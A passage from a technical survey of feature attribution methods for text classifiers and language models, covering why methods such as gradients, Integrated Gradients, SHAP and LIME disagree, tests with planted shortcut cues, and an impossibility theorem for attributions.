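Agreement was lower on easy texts than on ambiguous ones in all four datasets, with and without tying. This conflicts with the DeBERTa study's suggestion that methods agree more where the model performs better, but that suggestion is based on a comparison of five texts, so the result from the four datasets deserves more weight.

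They argue that an easy text contains many signs of the right answer, any of which would be enough. Small changes then hardly affect the prediction, so gradient-type methods have little to measure. An ambiguous text lies near the boundary between the classes, where small changes matter and the evidence stands out more. To support this, they measured how strongly the model's representation of a text reacts to small changes in its word embeddings. They call this curvature, though it is a slope. The reaction was weaker for texts that the model classified confidently (correlation −0.39) and stronger for texts on which its confidence varied during training (correlation 0.46).

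Their own figures for tying make it doubtful that this is the full explanation. With tying, the correlation between the slope and the variation in confidence fell to 0.06. If the slope caused the difference in agreement, that difference should have nearly disappeared too. But the average gap in agreement between easy and ambiguous texts was about 0.14 without tying and 0.13 with it. Also, a flat slope that shrank all the scores by the same factor would not change tau or Pearson's $r$.

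The redundant words in the three-word review don't quite explain this either, because redundancy makes the gradient and leave-one-out disagree with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, and Jukić and colleagues compared only Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and their Shapley variants. They left out LIME because it was too slow, and all their tasks used single texts.

### Which causes are established

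Interactions, baselines, paths and neighbourhoods can provably reverse a ranking, and so can the choice between norms and dot products or between signed and absolute scores. Experiments show that sampling error is large at the sample sizes people commonly use for KernelSHAP. They also show that tying affects agreement, although the evidence for transformers comes from one small model.

Entanglement is still a hypothesis, and so is the idea that flat surroundings make easy texts hard to explain. Baselines cause most of the disagreement in simulated data without interactions, but this looks unlikely for text.

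None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to the low correlations on transformers. Short sentences would allow a fairly direct test, because a 15-word sentence can be masked in only 32,768 ways, few enough to compute Shapley values for whole words without sampling. If leave-one-out used the same mask token and the same logit, any remaining difference between the two methods would come from interactions between words in the model. Repeating the comparison with padding instead of the mask token would then show how much the choice of baseline adds to the difference.

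## Tests in which the right answer is known

Comparing attribution methods with one another can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues compare attributions for a BERT classifier's prediction on an SST-2 sentence containing the name "eastwood". Plain gradient gave this token the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on people's names would find evidence for this in one attribution and against it in another.

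To find out which method is right, researchers need a model whose important words they know in advance. They can create one by adding to the training data a cue that reveals the label, and checking that the trained model uses it. A faithful method should rank the cue highest.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue, made of special tokens that the original texts did not contain:

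- Single token: a text with the token "#0" has label 0, and a text with "#1" has label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token cues imitate a shortcut that other researchers had found in classifiers trained on IMDB reviews. Those classifiers largely ignored the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A rating works as a cue only if its parts occur together and in the right order.

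Bastings and colleagues planted a cue by copying random texts from a dataset, inserting the special tokens at random positions and setting the label according to the rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model could not predict the label from that token alone. They did this for SST-2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

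Two checks confirmed that the models used the cues. On test texts that all contained a cue, every model trained with that cue was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

### Which methods found the planted tokens

The main measure, precision, was the share of planted tokens among the top one or two tokens, depending on how many tokens the cue had. The table averages the published precision over the three datasets. Integrated Gradients used logits and 100 steps, and LIME used 3,000 variants of each text.

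| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, token in context | BiLSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (L2 norm) | .99 | .95 | .99 | .77 | .51 | .53 |
| Gradient times input | .43 | .45 | .43 | 1.00 | .60 | .87 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | .43 | .45 | .43 | 1.00 | .78 | .86 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | .80 | .57 | .60 | 1.00 | .76 | .76 |
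| LIME | .99 | .75 | .75 | 1.00 | .78 | .77 |

Plain gradient was almost perfect on BERT, although some researchers consider it unsuitable because its scores have no sign. On the BiLSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token cues. Gradient times input did well on the BiLSTM but poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

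A method that found a single token did not always do well when there were two to find. Gradient times input found the single token in every BiLSTM test, but its precision was only 0.35 in the token-in-context test on IMDB, which had two. To find both, a reader would have had to go through 212 tokens of its ranking on average.

Small changes in configuration affected precision as much as the choice of method did. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking their norm cut plain gradient's precision on BERT from at least 0.87 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Using padding instead of the mask token as the baseline cut the average precision of Integrated Gradients for ordered pairs on BERT from 0.60 to 0.20. LIME's precision on BERT for the single token in toxic comments rose from 0.67 with 100 variants to 0.98 with 1,000.

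On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests. This is probably because BERT first rescales each embedding to a standard size, so shrinking the embeddings towards zero does not affect the rest of the network. The gradients along the path would then differ only by a common factor, and averaging them, the step that distinguishes Integrated Gradients, would not change the ranking of the words.

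Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may not replicate. The contrast between BERT and the BiLSTM is too large and consistent for this to be a concern. Bastings and colleagues did not test attention.

### Attention when only the articles matter

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attention with a stricter design. Before planting a cue, they kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A binary classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original text carries no information about the label, so a model that scores well above 50% must be using the cue.

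Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with one attention layer reached over 97% accuracy on 1,000 test reviews, which is practically impossible by luck. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

In two harder versions, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label. Those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The researchers trained 11 models per version, with these average results:

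| Position of the informative articles | Attention on them | Their share of words | Attention on the irrelevant articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% | 7.9% | none present | none present |
| First half | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

(The 12.6% is what remains after subtracting the other published averages from 100%.)

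When the informative articles were in the second half, the irrelevant ones received about as much attention. The results also varied greatly between runs. One model with informative articles in the first half gave them nearly all of its attention to articles, but the other runs showed a less clean pattern.

This is probably because the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from different words, so the model can detect the article from a neighbouring word's state, such as that of "beer" in "the beer".

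If only positive texts contained a planted word, a model could classify a text as negative because the word was missing, and there would be no token for an attribution method to highlight. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by putting an informative article in both classes, and Bastings and colleagues by using a cue for each label.

Zhou and colleagues did not test gradient or perturbation methods on the reviews, so the experiment can't show whether those methods would have done better. When they tested the methods on pictures with planted artefacts, none reliably gave all the credit to the altered region. SHAP did best, giving the region an average of 69% of the credit when it covered 40% of the picture.

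### Preferences when there is nothing to find

A planted cue tests whether a method finds the cue. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, examined which tokens the methods choose when there is no cue. They generated texts of 20 tokens and labelled them at random, so neither the position nor the type of a token was connected with the label. If a method still chose some positions or types more often than others, they counted this as bias.

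Kamp and colleagues trained ten copies of BERT and ten of ModernBERT, a more recent model, on three kinds of text, with 8,000 texts of each kind. The first kind was a random mixture of "table", "the" and full stops, and the second was a random mixture of full stops and commas. In the third, each text contained the same set of distinct punctuation marks in a random order. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts.

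Six methods then explained the predictions for 1,000 test texts, and the researchers recorded only the top token of each attribution. For every method, this gave a distribution $P$ over the 20 positions and another over the types of token. They compared each with a uniform distribution $U$ using the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+U),$$

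which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows the distances for position:

| Method | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT | Stops and commas, BERT | Stops and commas, ModernBERT | Distinct marks, BERT | Distinct marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | .39 | .24 | .53 | .66 | .44 | .05 |
| Gradient times input | .18 | .11 | .37 | .36 | .30 | .05 |
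| Integrated Gradients, unmultiplied | .15 | .07 | .11 | .16 | .23 | .04 |
| Integrated Gradients | .17 | .11 | .31 | .34 | .31 | .09 |
| LIME | .15 | .12 | .23 | .07 | .24 | .03 |
| Partition SHAP | .19 | .22 | .26 | .26 | .23 | .10 |

Plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six settings. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the text. In the same setting, unmultiplied Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions but favoured full stops over commas. A randomisation test ruled out sampling noise as the cause of these patterns.

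ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 combinations of method and text, while BERT had less bias towards certain types of token in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two kinds of bias, but two models are too few to establish one.

#### Whether the odd one out is the biased one

Kamp and colleagues also measured how far each method's distribution was from those of the other five. For position, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased in all six settings. For token type, this was true in four of the six settings. The two exceptions both involved stops and commas, where all the methods had little bias towards either type.

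The six matches for position are weaker evidence than they seem. Plain gradient accounts for five of them and Partition SHAP for the sixth, so the result is mostly about one method. The result also follows partly from how the measures work. If most methods are close to uniform, a method far from uniform will also be far from the others. If most methods had instead favored the first token, an unbiased method would have differed most from the rest.

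#### Bias in the method or in the model

Position doesn't help a model predict random labels, but the model may still favour some positions. For example, a pretrained model may react more strongly to the first token whatever the labels are, and a method that highlights that token is then faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from uniform combines the model's bias with the method's. They still conclude that the bias of the outlying methods should come from the methods themselves, because the experiments controlled for token position and type.

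Their own figures suggest that much of the position bias comes from the model. On the distinct punctuation marks, plain gradient's bias was 0.44 for BERT and only 0.05 for ModernBERT. They argue that the methods must add something too, since the model alone would produce the same bias in all of them. That doesn't necessarily follow, because plain gradient measures sensitivity and gradient times input measures saliency, so both could describe the same model correctly and still favour different positions.

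On BERT, plain gradient was thus the best method in the planted-shortcut test and the most biased one here. These results are compatible, probably because a decisive cue affects the output strongly enough to outweigh the method's bias toward certain positions. In a text without such a cue, even a mild bias can determine which token ranks first.

#### Sentences about causes

Another experiment used real sentences and a task the models could learn. Each text consisted of three sentences, either all or none of which described a causal relation, and the models had to tell the two kinds of text apart. Every set of three sentences appeared in all six possible orders, so each sentence came first in two orders, second in two and last in two. A method that always highlights the sentence with the strongest signal will therefore choose each position equally often.

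Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. On BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". On ModernBERT, the unmultiplied version of Integrated Gradients selected a mixture of causal verbs, punctuation, articles and words related to the topic.

Position bias was smaller than on the artificial texts. For BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. For ModernBERT, the bias was 0.01 to 0.03 in those texts and ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP in the causal texts.

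In the causal texts, the method that differed most from the others was again the most biased, but this time it was the unmultiplied version of Integrated Gradients for BERT and Partition SHAP for ModernBERT. A method that stands out on one kind of data therefore may not stand out on another. It is also still unclear whether the bias comes from the methods or from BERT itself, which may really rely more on the last sentence.

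Kamp and colleagues warn against generalising from their six methods to others, or from their artificial datasets to all random texts. They looked only at the top-ranked token and expect more disagreement, and stronger biases, further down the ranking.

### Known evidence in generative models

For a model that writes text, the right answer also depends on what the attribution is supposed to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that no single standard can therefore apply to all attribution methods for such models. For example, a method may attribute a word mostly to the words the model wrote just before it, which doesn't show which part of the user's prompt mattered.

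#### Actors' names in GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted cues that look more natural than "#0". They trained GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative film reviews and "B" for positive ones. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with one of two names, using one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

GPT-2 classified 84% of the positive test reviews correctly with the original actor's name, but only 54% when that name was replaced with the one associated with negative reviews. A good attribution method should give this name a higher score than a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients.

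Eshuijs and colleagues' method, Head-based Token Attribution, did about as well as LIME by one measure of separation and better by another. It selects the attention heads that push the output towards one of the answers. In these heads, it multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the attended vector favours one answer over the other, so a full stop with a large weight but no effect would score zero. The researchers designed the method after finding which heads processed the planted names, so the test suits it particularly well. They caution that it could mislead when a model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at its final token.

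#### One example that settles the rule

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) gave models a list of examples and a question that followed the same rule. In one task, the examples turned "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. Only one example, which turned "vvv" into "vvvvv", showed that the rule was to add two. An attribution method passed if it gave this example the highest total score. With ten examples, a method would pass by chance 10% of the time.

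The tests used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the tasks, and included only questions the models answered correctly. Erasing one example at a time generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, plain gradient was usually the best and Integrated Gradients the worst. Attention weights generally did poorly. No method was reliable across all tasks and models. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but did as well or better when the number of examples rose to 50 or 100.

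Ye and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients fails because the points between an all-zero prompt and the real one no longer represent the same task. A padding baseline did even worse than zeros on the only model where they compared the two.

Even erasing the decisive example often had little effect because the model already favored one rule by default, which casts doubt on whether that example was the right answer. In a task where the rule concerned either the form of the verb or the first word, the smallest model strongly favored the verb rule. Without the decisive example, it answered 98% of the questions correctly if the rule concerned the verb, and 2% if it concerned the first word. Erasure identified the decisive example in 50% of cases in this task, compared with 92% in the task with the letters, where the default was weaker.

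Ye and colleagues present this as a limitation of erasure. But when the default happened to be right, the model would have given the same answer without the decisive example, so it isn't clear that the example mattered. The test can't show whether the model ignored the example or used it and had the default as a backup, much as either of the redundant words "wonderful" and "superb" can substitute for the other.

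#### Answers hidden in a longer text

Another way to create known evidence is to put the answer to a question into an otherwise irrelevant text. Pramanik and colleagues joined part of a story to a science passage and asked a question about the passage. Their score is the share of attribution on the relevant words of the passage minus the share on the story. Integrated Gradients and attention rollout scored below zero on all four models, meaning they assigned more attribution to the story than to the relevant words.

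This result is weak evidence. A score defined this way can't exceed 1, yet several methods have published scores between 2 and 5. Two AI models chose the relevant words, and nobody checked that the tested models used them. A language model may be able to answer a question such as where photosynthesis takes place without the passage.

Invented facts avoid that problem. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, used tests in which a long text contains planted sentences that assign values to keys, or a chain of variables in which each takes its value from the one before. They measured how much of this evidence each method recovered in Qwen3-8B when it could select only the top 10% of the tokens. The table shows five of the seven methods:

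| Evidence to recover | Perturbation | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of two keys | 39% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 67% |
| Values of eight keys | 1% | 8% | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Chain of two steps, among other chains | 27% | 83% | 81% | 72% | 94% |
| Chain of four steps | 19% | 71% | 70% | 68% | 71% |

DeltaTrace, the researchers' own method, replaces derivatives with ratios of differences, as DeepLIFT does. AttnLRP, which passes credit back through the layers by rules adapted to attention, recovered the least evidence of all seven methods for two keys but came second for the two-step chain. This may be partly because the methods had to explain the whole reply for the keys but only the answer for the chains.

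Choosing 10% of the tokens at random would recover about 10% of the evidence. With eight keys, only DeltaTrace did better than that. Liang and colleagues did not test plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or raw attention, so the figures can't show how the most common methods would perform on a current model.

### The rest of the ranking

Planted evidence gives a right answer for only a few tokens. Suppose two methods rank the planted token first in a 20-token text, which gives them perfect precision, and rank the other 19 at random. Of the 190 pairs of tokens, the methods agree on the order of the 19 that contain the planted token. Over the other 171, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so Kendall's tau is about 0.1. Methods with perfect precision can therefore show nearly all the disagreement that researchers have measured on transformers, and the test doesn't show which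 method is right about the other tokens.

Artificial cues may also be unusually easy to find. "#0" is new to the model, has no meaning apart from the label and determines the label on its own or with one other token. In a natural review, the evidence is usually spread over several words that interact. The actors' names are closer to natural evidence because they changed some predictions and not others, but they too are isolated words, and their influence wasn't designed to depend on the rest of the sentence. Bastings and colleagues chose word-level cues partly because highlighted words are a poor way to show more abstract shortcuts, such as a grammatical pattern at a certain position. A method that passes all of these tests may still fail on a model that relies on such a pattern.

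## Whether disagreement shows that the methods are wrong

A planted cue can show that a method missed a particular token. Some researchers draw a broader conclusion without any cue, from the disagreement alone. Their argument has three premises:

1. For one trained model and one prediction, there is exactly one correct ranking of the tokens by importance.
2. Every attribution method is an attempt to find that ranking.
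3. The methods produce different rankings.
4. Therefore, at most one of the methods is faithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the comparisons on transformers leave little doubt about the third. The dispute is about the first two.

### Whether there is one correct ranking

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model "can only have a single feature importance ranking for its decision", because the same parameters should always produce the same ranking. They infer that when methods disagree, at least one of them, and possibly all of them, must be unfaithful.

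The model's parameters determine its output for every possible input, but they don't produce a ranking of words until someone defines importance. Similarly, a census and a map give the population and area of every town, but which town is largest depends on whether "largest" means the most people or the most land. In the review with the redundant words "wonderful" and "superb", one model had two opposite rankings, each correct by its own definition.

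Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. They suggest that a ranking may capture only a small part of the model's behaviour, so several rankings could be right. They also point out that people find it hard to say what the ideal ranking would be. One example is the MNLI sentence pair "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". The average tau between the methods was 0.05 on this pair, and it isn't obvious which words should come first.

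The point about people is the weaker of the two. If annotators can't rank the words, we have no standard for judging plausibility, but the model could still have a definite ranking that nobody can guess. The point about narrow slices counts against the first premise, but some models could still have a single correct ranking. Neely and colleagues themselves planned to build artificial data with one guaranteed ranking.

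We can work out when the model does settle the order of two tokens. Let $v(S)$ again be the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The difference between the Shapley values of tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so this is an average over all the contexts $S$ in which one of the two tokens could appear without the other. Leave-one-out uses the bracketed difference for only one context, the one that contains all the other tokens. LIME also averages this difference, with its own weights, if it runs on all variants and has no cap on the number of words.

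If token $i$ gives a higher output than token $j$ in every context, all three methods must therefore rank $i$ above $j$, as long as they remove words in the same way and rank by signed score. If $i$ gives a higher output in only some contexts and a lower one in others, the order depends on the weights given to the contexts, and the model doesn't determine which weights are right. A model may therefore determine only part of a ranking. The first premise holds for the whole ranking only if no pair of tokens changes order between contexts, as in a model without interactions.

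### Whether the methods look for the same thing

Sarpong and Commey argue that plain gradients and KernelSHAP "compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed". They consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) similarly calls it a fallacy to assume that there is a "true explanation" that every method should approximate.

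Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list several misconceptions about explainable AI (XAI), including the beliefs that there is one best explanation technique and that explanation methods can be wrong. An explanation has to be much simpler than the model, so it must leave something out, and each method correctly describes the aspect of the model it covers.

They also argue that different purposes need different explanations. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what would have to change for the model to accept it. The answer "be younger" doesn't help an applicant who plans to apply again, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision as discriminatory needs it.

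Methods can be wrong, however. KernelSHAP is meant to estimate Shapley values, so when two runs on the same text disagree, at least one must be a poor estimate. A method can also fail to describe the trained model at all. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, and several methods still produced much the same heatmaps. According to Sarpong and Commey, one of these methods was guided backpropagation, a gradient method with altered rules for passing the signal back. Researchers can detect this kind of error without comparing one method with another.

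A method can also compute what it is defined to compute and still be unsuitable for a particular task. Gradient times input often failed to find the planted tokens in BERT, although the software presumably computed it correctly. Freiesleben and König could accept this criticism of the method, because they want researchers to judge explanations by how well they serve a stated purpose.

### The reply that users ask only one question

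Even if the methods compute different quantities, users may read every heatmap as showing which words mattered most. Bastings and Filippova found that identifying those words is the goal of many papers on attention, whether or not it is stated. Krishna and colleagues report that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had run into disagreements between explanations in their daily work. These data scientists would have had little reason to see a conflict if they had thought the methods measured different things.

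There is also some evidence that users don't know what distinguishes the methods. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 23.5% had not known which method to choose and 26.5% had been unclear about how to set a method's parameters. These percentages would fit a sample of only 34 people. According to the paper, part of the problem is that the methods' developers often introduce parameters without explaining what they mean.

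*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites user studies in which conflicting explanations lowered people's trust in a system. It also warns that someone with bad intentions could justify an unfair decision by picking whichever explanation looks best. Justifying a decision this way would be much harder if readers knew what each method measures.

The reply is therefore right about how people use attributions, but the original argument still fails. The question "Which words mattered most?" is too vague to have a single answer when words interact. If two people read opposite answers from two heatmaps, at least one of them has probably misread a heatmap, but both methods may still be correct.

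The argument does work for a precise question. For example, "Which single word, if replaced by the mask token, would lower this logit most?" has one answer (apart from ties), and any method that ranks another word first answers it wrongly. But we can find out which methods are wrong without relying on their disagreement, by masking each word in turn and measuring the logit.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, take a middle position. They don't expect methods to agree, but they argue that results from one method can't support a general claim about a model. They trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted regions changed when they fine-tuned the networks. The table shows the average overlap between the regions before and after fine-tuning, on 2,430 images that all three networks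 classified correctly both times:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | .78 | .64 |
| DenseNet201 | .70 | .69 |
| ResNet50V2 | .52 | .38 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Both results can be correct as measurements, but neither shows that one network's explanations are more stable in general. The experiment used images and two closely related gradient methods, but the same reasoning applies to text. "Integrated Gradients gives this word the highest score" is a safer claim than "this word was the most important".

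### Whether agreement shows that the methods are right

Evaluating a method by its agreement with others relies on the converse idea, that agreement makes a method more credible. Chaszczewicz objects that this assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues add that without an independent standard, a rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

Jukić and colleagues argue that researchers should combine several tests of faithfulness, including agreement between methods, because every test has drawbacks. This is reasonable if agreement provides some information of its own, which depends on why the methods agree.

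Suppose one token in a 20-token text is decisive. Two methods each have a 50% chance of ranking it first, and a method that misses it ranks one of the other 19 tokens first at random. If their errors are independent, both methods are right in 25% of cases, and both rank the same wrong token first in about 1.3%. When they agree, they are right 95% of the time.

Now suppose that both methods favour the start of a text and always choose the first token when they miss the decisive one, which is somewhere else. They are both right in 25% of cases and both choose the first token in another 25%. When they agree, they are right half the time, as often as either method is alone, so their agreement adds no information. Agreement also adds nothing if the second method repeats the first one's calculation.

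Many agreements between real methods are closer to this second situation. The pairs that correlated best in the comparisons on text, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, share a calculation. Methods with different names can even be identical. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that one common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit back through the network, equals gradient times input in networks that use only ReLU units and no bias terms.

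In the planted-cue tests on BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical results, but plain gradient was far better at finding the cues. Choosing the two methods because they agreed would therefore have been a mistake, although plain gradient was often the most biased on random texts.

#### What independence would require

Two methods provide independent evidence if they go wrong for different reasons. Their rankings can still be similar, and should be if both methods are good.

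LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on texts with many words missing. If the model's predictions on such texts are unusual, both methods may be wrong in the same way. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building a model that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that both methods use, so neither explanation revealed the discrimination. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can also share an error if both use a badly chosen padding token as the baseline.

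Independent methods would also have to measure the same quantity. Such methods are hard to find, because those that define importance in the same way usually share a baseline or a way of removing words. For example, two sampling procedures for Shapley values might both replace absent words with a mask token. If they use different random samples and still agree, the sampling error is probably small, but their agreement can't show that the mask token was a good substitute for an absent word, or that Shapley values are what the user needs.

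Researchers could plant cues and record how often two methods choose the same wrong token. Agreement between methods that rarely make the same mistake would deserve more weight.

#### Agreement on the wrong question

Even when the methods agree and are correct, their result may not answer the user's question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical connection with the target but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose a model predicts temperature from a thermometer's reading and the thermometer's error, which is unrelated to the temperature. The best model subtracts the error from the reading.

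The paper reports that for a linear model like this one, several gradient and propagation methods reduce to the model's weights, here 1 and −1. Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients also give importance to suppressors. All these methods would correctly show that the model uses the error. But a user would be wrong to conclude that the error indicates high or low temperatures, however many methods agreed.

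### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what users can infer from some attributions. Later papers often cite the result, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, in discussions of disagreement. It concerns methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output on the baseline distribution $\mu$, which may be a single baseline input.
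- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. ("Linear" describes the method here, and the model can be as non-linear as one likes.)

The user wants to know how the output would change if feature $j$ moved by up to $\delta$ from its current value while the other features stayed the same. There are two candidate behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$. For example, the output might rise as the feature increases, or it might fall. The user sees only the attribution and chooses between the two using a rule that may involve chance.

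Specificity is the probability that the rule gives the right answer for a model that follows $g^{(0)}$, and sensitivity is the same probability for a model that follows $g^{(1)}$. Both refer to the worst case among all such models in the class. Under two assumptions, the theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would reach this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

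The first assumption is that the feature can take a continuous range of values extending beyond the neighbourhood, and that the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of this range outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the class of models contains every model that follows the candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption if the candidate behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

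An example with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. The feature has the value 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the output changes between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A is the straight line $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Raising the feature slightly increases the output of A and decreases the output of B, but the user can't tell from the score which model it came from.

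#### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness, such as plain gradient and leave-one-out. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is enough to determine with certainty whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. In the example, its scores of 1 and −1 distinguish the two models. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, because most methods recover their behaviour correctly.

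The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that Integrated Gradients misleads users about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using the models $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$. The sign of the attribution matched the direction of the slope more often than not, but the error rate was high, between 25% and 50%.

Trained networks could be more regular than the worst case, so the researchers tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers ran no experiments on text.

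For text, whether the theorem applies also depends on the kind of change the user has in mind. It applies to slight shifts in a token's embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would cover swapping a word for other words. The theorem doesn't cover the simplest question, what happens when a word is removed, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values.

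Finally, the theorem doesn't compare methods with each other, so it doesn't support Sarpong and Commey's claim that "disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable". They infer this from their summary of the theorem, which is that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. But in the example with models A and B, every complete and linear method gives the same score of 1. The theorem is a better argument against relying on agreement, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both models and neither shows which way the output will move.

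Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. This can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, if its output can't change too abruptly.

### What one score per token cannot express

The theorem's counterexamples need only one feature. When words interact, attributions can also fail to answer the simple question about removing words.

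Consider a classifier that recognises complaints. "The hotel fails to please" is a complaint, and so is "The hotel never pleases", but "The hotel never fails to please" is praise. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if "never" and "fails" are present and 0 if they are absent. A model that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is present computes

$$f(a,b) = a + b - 2ab .$$

With both words present, the output is 0, the same as for the baseline with neither. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1 - 2b$, and Integrated Gradients averages it along the path on which both words go from 0 to 1 together:

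$$\int_0^1 (1-2t)\,dt = 0 .$$

Shapley values are zero too, because "never" raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second. Leave-one-out gives each word −1, since removing either one turns the praise into a complaint. The table compares this model with two others that also output 0 for the full text:

| | Exactly one of the two | Constant model | Each word lowers the output by 1 |
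|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Output with one word | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Leave-one-out | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for the first model as for one that ignores its input. Leave-one-out gives different scores for those two models, but the same scores for the first model and the third, where the words don't interact. A user who had both kinds of score could tell all three models apart because the methods disagree about the first one.

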